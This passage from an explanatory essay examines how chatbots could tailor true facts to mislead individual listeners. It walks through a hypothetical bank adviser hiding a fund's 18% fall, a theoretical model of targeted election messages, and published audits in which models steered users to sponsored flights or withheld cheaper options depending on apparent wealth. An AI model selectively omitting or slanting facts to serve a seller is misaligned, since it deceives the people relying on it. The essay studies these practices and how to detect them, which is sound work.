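This equals N when ρ is 0, and it equals 1 when ρ is 1, however many advisers there are. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation for copies of the same language model answering 50 questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured it for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecasting the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about world events.

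| Forecasters | Correlation between errors | Independent forecasters they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Three models from different companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Three people, using the range Spiro cites for human crowds | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |

By this measure, someone who asks all three companies' models learns little more than someone who asks one. But the correlation partly reflects bad luck that all forecasters share. If three models each put the chance of heads at 50% and the coin lands tails, all three are off by the same amount in the same direction, though none has made a mistake.

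Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each has a known answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 such questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. These models are now old, but the pattern suggests progress could make models' errors more alike.

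Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two students who had never met would often choose the same one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement between models can fall almost to zero, depending on what the analyst counts as independent and which models and questions are included.

Shared errors in models also don't necessarily spread to people. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The site's forecasts moved toward the answers that language models later produced, but no more than would be expected from forecasts moving toward the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus also attracts skilled forecasters, who were more accurate than any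 of the models and had little reason to copy them.

A slant is worse than a random error because it does not cancel out, even among independent advisers. If each adviser leans toward a sale by an amount b, consulting more of them averages out their random errors but leaves an error of b. If every bank pays commission, thousands of human advisers who have never met will all lean toward selling. A single system can have the same effect without that shared incentive, because one instruction from the bank reaches every conversation.

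Tailoring statements to each listener can hide that they all mislead in the same direction. Margaret's mistake about her capital and Daniel's about the fee look unrelated, but both make the fund seem more suitable than it is. If a bank's adviser chooses its facts to suit each customer, it could create hundreds of different false beliefs that all lead to the same purchase.

Competition between systems helps only if their slants differ. Rival banks' advisers would favour different funds, so their slants might roughly cancel on which fund is best. But they would all still lean toward buying a fund over alternatives such as paying off a mortgage. Even when slants cancel, they do so only in the average across the population. If one assistant makes half the population four points too optimistic and another makes the other half four points too pessimistic, the average belief is accurate even though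 each person is off by four points. An individual benefits only by consulting both assistants.

The studies of shared errors used factual questions and forecasts. Competing assistants plausibly also share a bias in which true facts they emphasize, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Different truths for different voters

When someone speaks to millions of people in public, they all hear the same account, but a chatbot can give each person a different one. Titova (2025) proves in *Targeted Advertising in Elections* that this can matter even if every account is true and every listener reasons perfectly.

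In Titova's model, a challenger tries to replace the current policy. The challenger cannot lie but can be vague by naming a range of possible outcomes that includes the real one.

In a hypothetical election with 100 voters, 40 want to cut a tax by 2 points, 20 want to leave it alone, and 40 want to raise it by 4 points. The challenger has a secret plan, which the voters think is equally likely to be anything from a 10-point cut to a 10-point rise. They dislike an outcome in proportion to the square of its distance from what they want. The 20 who want no change will always vote against the challenger, so the challenger needs votes from both of the other groups to reach 51.

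No public message can win them both. If a voter wants a change of v and the plan would bring a change of d, the plan's advantage over leaving the tax alone is

v² − (v − d)² = 2vd − d²

A voter who has heard only a range averages this over the range. The d² part always counts against the plan, so people who want a cut will support it only if they expect a cut on average, and people who want a rise only if they expect a rise on average. Voters who have all heard the same message expect the same average change, so at least one of the two groups votes no.

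Private messages avoid this obstacle:

| Voters | What they want | What the challenger tells them | What they expect on average | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Cut of 2 points | "Between a cut of 4 and a rise of 2" | Cut of 1 point | Yes |
| 20 | No change | Anything | Anything | No |
| 40 | Rise of 4 points | "Between a cut of 4 and a rise of 8" | Rise of 2 points | Yes |

The challenger made each range just wide enough that the voters who hear it are indifferent between the plan and no change, and Titova assumes that indifferent voters vote yes. Suppose the real plan is a rise of 1 point. Both messages are true, and the challenger wins by 80 votes to 20. If the voters had known the plan, the 40 who wanted a cut would have voted no with the 20 who wanted no change, and the challenger would have lost by 60 to 40.

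The challenger wins whenever the plan lies between a cut of 4 points and a rise of 2, which happens 30% of the time. With public messages, the challenger never wins. A majority would have rejected each of these winning plans if they had known it, except the plan to change nothing. Polarisation makes it easier to win this way. If the third group wanted a rise of 5 points instead of 4, the challenger could win 34% of the time by adjusting the ranges.

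The voters know that the challenger is being vague and, on average, draw the right conclusion from what they hear. Someone who wanted a cut and voted for a rise of 1 point was unlucky, because the same message would more often have meant a cut. Margaret's mistake is different because it depends on a poor assumption about regular payments.

The result depends on several assumptions besides the ban on lying:

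- **The challenger knows what each voter wants.** A listener model supplies this.
- **The messages stay private.** If the two groups saw each other's messages, the targeting would be no better than a public statement.
- **Only the challenger targets.** If both candidates do it with equal skill, all the relevant information comes out.
- **People vote partly to express a preference.** Voters who cared only about the result would ask what it meant if their vote was decisive. It would mean that the people who want the opposite had also voted yes, which is a reason for suspicion. Titova shows that this reasoning removes the challenger's advantage completely only if voters care about nothing but the result.

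The effect weakens when voters compare messages, but the challenger can still win if only a few do. In the tax example, someone who wants a rise and sees the other group's message learns that the plan is at most a rise of 2 and more likely a cut, and votes no. Someone who wants a cut learns nothing new from the other message, because it gives a wider range. The challenger can therefore lose up to 29 of the 40 voters who want a rise and still get 51 votes. Private conversations between friends might never reach more voters than that, but a journalist who obtained both messages could reach all 40 in a day. An opponent could also tell the people who want a cut that the plan is a rise.

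Titova recommends publishing all the ads in a campaign. Facebook gave a British parliamentary committee 1,433 targeted ads from the campaign to leave the European Union, but only in 2018, two years after the vote. Publishing chatbot conversations would be much harder, because they also contain what users said.

Comparing notes would help the bank's customers less than it helps these voters. If Margaret and Daniel met, each would learn a fact or two, but neither would learn about the 18% fall, because the adviser told nobody about it. They would need a journalist, a rival bank or the fund's own documents to find out.

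Titova has proved that targeted truths can decide an election under these conditions, but this is a theoretical result, not an observed one. Campaigns targeted voters long before chatbots. In 1960, John F. Kennedy's campaign distributed two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights to African American churches. Such cases show that politicians find targeting worthwhile, but they don't show that it changed who won.

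### Learning from millions of reactions

A system can learn to mislead people without anyone designing it to. Suppose the bank lets its adviser vary which true fact it puts first, records who buys, and repeats whatever leads to more sales. Retired customers might buy more often after hearing about quarterly payments, because many of them conclude that their capital is safe. The adviser would then stress the payments to retired customers. Because the bank would record purchases but not customers' beliefs, it might not know why stressing the payments increased sales.

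Scale makes this kind of learning possible. The bank needs about 30,000 customers, 15,000 for each opening fact, to find out reliably whether changing the fact raises purchases from 10% to 11%. A human adviser could finish about three such comparisons in a 40-year career, even with perfect records. A system with 100 million users could run a separate comparison for each of more than 3,000 kinds of customer. That much data on each kind would make its tailored messages less likely to do worse than a generic one.

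What the system learns depends on what counts as success. If the bank recorded complaints and early withdrawals as well as purchases, the system might learn to favor an honest emphasis over a misleading one. But the bank can record a purchase within seconds, while Margaret may not regret hers for years. The strongest evidence for this worry comes from models that learned to single out susceptible users, though those users were simulated.

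Companies that show ads in chatbots already learn from users' reactions on a large scale, though they use what they learn to choose ads and say that it does not affect answers. ChatGPT began showing ads to some American users in February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company selects ads using the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. By March, OpenAI was reporting "ongoing improvements in the relevance of ads as we learn from feedback".

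Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model helps select ads in ChatGPT by interpreting what a user wants over several turns of conversation. This is a working model of the listener, although it predicts which ad will interest someone, not what they will infer from it.

Advertising in chatbots has grown quickly. ChatGPT's ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and they were available in 89 countries. Google shows ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, found them under later answers as well as the first.

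OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it will label them clearly, and that it does not optimise for the time people spend in the app. During the initial test, it kept ads away from conversations about health and politics. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, so a bank that advertised there could not find out from OpenAI which customers had responded to which fact. OpenAI could learn much more, because it holds both the conversations and the reactions.

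If OpenAI keeps these promises, its advertising system chooses which product to show someone, while the bank's adviser chooses which facts to give them about it. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an ad talk to an agent that a business sponsors. An agent like this could do what the bank's adviser does, because it would represent the seller and could respond to what each customer tells it. The promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers offers little protection here, because the conversation is itself the ad.

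## How could anyone tell that a system is fitting its facts to the listener?

An auditor can ask a system the same question under different user profiles and compare the facts in its answers. Such audits from 2025 and 2026 show that chatbots often give different people different information. None has yet shown that a system picks true facts according to what will mislead each listener, partly because an honest adviser would also tell Margaret and Daniel different things.

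### Why checking statements misses the problem

Checking claims one at a time works well for finding false ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of fact-checking methods, describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with filed data. In a test with 600 incorrect claims, VeriFin accepted none, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92. But VeriFin would also accept everything the bank's adviser told Margaret.

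*SoK* points out that a sound claim can still mislead when readers infer more than it states, and that splitting a text into separate claims may lose what the text implies but doesn't state. A fact-checker who sees only "There is a cheaper version" can't know that Daniel needs his money in eighteen months.

Someone who read Margaret's whole conversation and knew the fund would notice that the adviser never mentioned the 18% fall. But every short answer leaves out most of the facts. The reader would need to see other customers' conversations to tell whether the adviser left it out because Margaret is about to retire or because it never mentions the fall to anyone.

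### Auditing the fund

A paired-profile audit of the bank's adviser would have five steps:

1. List the facts that matter, using the fund's documents, before reading any answers. Here they are the return, the quarterly payments, the 140 securities, the 18% fall, the annual charge, and the cheaper version with its two-year condition.
2. Write profiles that differ in one respect. For example, a second Margaret could have the same age and savings but plan to work for another ten years.
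3. Ask the same question under each profile, many times, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next.
4. Record which facts each answer contains, their order and their wording, such as whether the adviser calls the fall "only" 18%.
5. Repeat everything with the sales goal removed from the adviser's instructions.

The last step helps separate the listener's needs from the speaker's goal. Suppose the audit finds that the adviser mentions the 18% fall in these shares of its answers (the numbers are invented):

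| | Retires next year | Retires in ten years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No sales goal** | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| **Sales goal** | 30% | 60% | −30 points |

When the adviser has nothing to sell, it mentions the fall more often to the Margaret who most needs to know about it than to the other Margaret. This reverses when it has a fund to sell. If the sales goal had reduced how often it mentioned the fall by the same amount for both, the adviser would be slanted but would not be fitting its omissions to the customer.

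An audit like this is cheap because it needs no human participants. By the standards used earlier to size the missing experiment, detecting a difference between 30% and 60% would take about 40 answers per profile, and detecting one between 50% and 60% would take just under 400.

Comparing answers doesn't reveal a fact that all of them omit, though. In the original example, neither Margaret nor Daniel hears about the 18% fall, so the auditor finds the omission only by checking both answers against the full list of facts.

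Outsiders would also struggle with the last step. A journalist could pose as several customers but couldn't switch off the adviser's sales goal, and would have to ask an independent expert what each customer needed to hear. The bank or a regulator with access to the system could run the whole audit.

### What published audits have found

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues asked six chatbots four questions about quitting smoking while posing as twelve people, from a 16-year-old student to a retired pharmacist. They counted how many of seven kinds of fact each answer contained. Every model named prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. In five of the six models, people who claimed expertise got fewer of these kinds of fact than novices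 did.

These chatbots weren't selling anything, and some of the differences may have helped the listener. US regulators have not approved the medicines for helping teenagers quit, so a chatbot could have good reason not to recommend them to a teenager. The scoring also couldn't distinguish recommending a medicine from warning against it. Because the twelve people differed in several ways, including how long they had smoked, the researchers don't attribute the differences in the chatbots' answers to age or expertise alone.

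Yousefi and colleagues then told the models to give everyone the same core facts, which the researchers call a "factual floor", but let them adapt the tone. This narrowed the gap between age groups in mentions of prescription medicines by 25 to 62 percentage points. But it also led one model, Grok 4.3, to mention health risks in only 63% of its answers, down from 83%.

A bank could set a similar floor by requiring its adviser to tell every customer about the worst fall, the annual charge and the two-year condition. Margaret and Daniel would then each have heard the fact they needed. A floor also makes checking easier, because an inspector can see from a single conversation whether the adviser kept to it.

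A model can react to a person's age or occupation even when no file lists them. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) describes an audit of how clues to identity in people's writing affect answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and pay. The audit found that models were more likely to slant factual answers toward conservative views when the person asking seemed older. An auditor who types every question in the same style could miss differences like these.

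A listener's needs are easier to identify when the listener states them. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that could look up a user's finances or read their email before recommending flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. The 32 fictional users all chose from the same options. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

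The agents rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight existed, although nobody had told them to sell anything. A difference that works against the listener therefore does not prove a sales goal. Hiding the users' financial details removed most of the gap, but hiding other details, such as their jobs, sometimes widened it. Setting a price limit in dollars nearly eliminated the gap in most of the capable models.

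Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the situation closest to the bank's in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, because they gave the speaker a goal as well as information about the listener. They told 23 models, acting as booking assistants, to favour sponsored airlines whose tickets cost nearly twice as much. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

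In a second test, users asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The assistants often brought up a sponsored flight anyway. Wu and colleagues found slanted wording but no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. They had picked the sponsors at random, so a neutral assistant would have described the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so about 95% of the time. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, it did so for 43% of well-off users and 18% of poor ones.

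So at least one model adjusted its sales pitch to the listener without getting the facts wrong, but this doesn't show that it exploited what it knew about the listener. Overpaying hurts a wealthy traveller less, so the models may have been sparing the poorer users. The researchers also used another language model to judge the wording, and they didn't measure what any listener came to believe.

Users can sometimes protect themselves by adding a short request to their message, but only if they know to do so. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that such a request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in openly available models, and to zero in the OpenAI models tested.

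Developers could instead have a model select the facts before tailoring the answer to the person asking. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes removing irrelevant personal details from a question, writing a neutral answer, and only then adapting its presentation. Someone would still have to decide which details are irrelevant. Margaret's retirement date must stay in the question, because it is why she needs to hear about the 18% fall.

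### Scoring beliefs and omissions

An audit shows what the adviser told each customer, but not whether the customer ended up with a false belief. The belief-misalignment score of Abdulhai and colleagues is meant to fill that gap. For each relevant fact, it takes the distance between the truth (1 if true, 0 if false) and the listener's confidence in it. It adds up these distances before and after the conversation:

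misalignment = (total distance after − total distance before) / number of messages from the speaker

Suppose Margaret is 50% confident that the fund could lose a tenth of its value in a year, which is true, and 40% confident that it suits her, which is false. Her total distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. After two messages from the adviser, her confidence in these claims is 20% and 70% respectively, so the distance is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The score is (1.5 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.3. A negative score would mean that the adviser had brought her closer to the truth.

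Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were, and their ratings correlated with this score at 0.788. Four other measures had correlations between 0.584 and 0.738. The best of those measured how far beliefs moved in any direction, so taking the truth into account brought only a modest improvement in this small sample.

Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a small model to keep the score low while persuading a buyer to visit a house. It averaged 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version of the model. Its success at the task was also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. The researchers graded the model with the same score they had trained it on, so it may partly have learned to satisfy the scoring system.

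The listener was always a trusting language model, and a simulated customer won't share Margaret's belief that regular payments mean safety unless somebody thinks to include it. Despite these limits, an auditor could use the score to test directly for fitting. The auditor would give one simulated listener Margaret's beliefs and another Daniel's, then show both messages to both listeners. If each message misleads its intended recipient more than the other message does, the adviser has fitted its facts to the customer.

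*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares the facts a model had with what its answer conveyed, and needs no simulated listener. One AI system breaks the model's source material into single facts and weights each from 1 to 3 by its importance to the task. Another scores how the answer treated each fact, from 0 to 1, on four kinds of manipulation: leaving it out, distorting it, changing the subject and being vague. The method averages the four scores for each fact, then takes a weighted average over all the facts.

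On 600 answers that experts had labelled, DECOR ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one 93.5% of the time. Asking GPT-4o whether an answer was deceptive scored 89.9%. On 47 longer conversations, DECOR scored only 65.4%, where guessing would score 50%.

These tests included fabrication as well as misleading truths, and the score for distortion contributed most to DECOR's accuracy. DECOR might do worse on an adviser that never distorts a fact. Suppose the adviser leaves out the 18% fall and treats everything else fairly. The fall would score 1 for omission and 0 on the other three counts, an average of 0.25. If the fall carries 3 of the 12 points of total weight, the final score is about 0.06 out of 1, even though the omission could ruin Margaret's retirement.

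The weights also depend on the task. An auditor using DECOR on the fund should set them separately for each customer, so that the two-year condition counts for more with Daniel than with someone who plans to hold the fund for ten years.

### Showing people the system's picture of them

Customers could check for themselves whether a system is fitting its facts to them if they could see and change what it assumes about them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the dashboard mentioned earlier, a panel beside the chat, with 19 people, mostly students and researchers. Users could correct the chatbot's estimates of them and get a new answer.

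After six messages, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Users rated their wish to see the estimates at 6.1 out of 7. Nearly half used the controls to uncover biased answers, in effect running their own small paired-profile audits. One participant lowered the setting for socioeconomic status, asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and got one for eight days.

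Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it saw them. That same link could lead Margaret to trust the bank's adviser, which needs an accurate picture of her to mislead her. The panel also showed only broad traits. Margaret could correct her age, but she would learn more from a line reading "believes regular payments mean safety". The test used Llama 2, which is now very old, and current systems may hold more detailed pictures of their users.

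### What the law covers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can find an advertisement or sales pitch deceptive without finding a false sentence in it. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) says it will judge the advertisement or pitch as a whole, examining "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Leaving out important information can count as deception, and the FTC need only show that a practice is likely to mislead, not that it has misled anyone.

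When a seller targets a particular group, such as the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. So it would judge a pitch to people nearing retirement by what they would conclude, not by what an accountant would. Sellers aren't responsible for outlandish misreadings by a few people, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But the FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it. If a company's system chose a sentence because it predicted Margaret's mistake, the company would have difficulty arguing that the mistake was outlandish. Proving intent would be harder if the system had only learned which sentences sell.

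The policy covers spoken sales talk, so a private chat is not exempt, although the policy has no specific rule for a message written for one person. The FTC has no authority over banks, whose own regulators enforce similar rules, but it could apply this standard to most other companies' sales chatbots. Its reach is narrower when nobody is selling anything. The FTC (2016) limits its policy on disguised advertising to commercial speech, which may not include a chatbot's slanted answers about an election.

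In July 2026, the FTC proposed another AI policy. According to National Law Review's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026), the agency believes a company may be deceiving people if it advertises a system as accurate while steering its answers toward undisclosed objectives. A hidden sales goal could fit that description, whether or not the system tailors its answers to the listener. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing it would violate the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of accuracy.

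The European Union restricts the targeting itself. Its Digital Services Act bars online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from using sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions, to profile people for ad targeting, and from showing minors ads based on any profiling. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, adds rules for political ads. Campaigns may use personal data to target these ads online only if they collected it directly from the person and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data, even with consent. Publishers must label political ads, identify who paid for them and disclose any targeting. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply.

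Neither law would cover the bank's own adviser, which is not a platform of that kind and carries no political ads. The political rules probably cover a chatbot that messages voters for a party, since they apply to political advertising in any medium. It is less clear whether adapting a reply to what a voter has just typed counts as "targeting" that voter. A general-purpose assistant that answers political questions probably falls outside the rules unless someone has paid for its answers or designed them to influence the vote. The regulation also provides for a public archive of online political ads, but an archive works best when many people see the same ad, and a chatbot's conversations may all be different.
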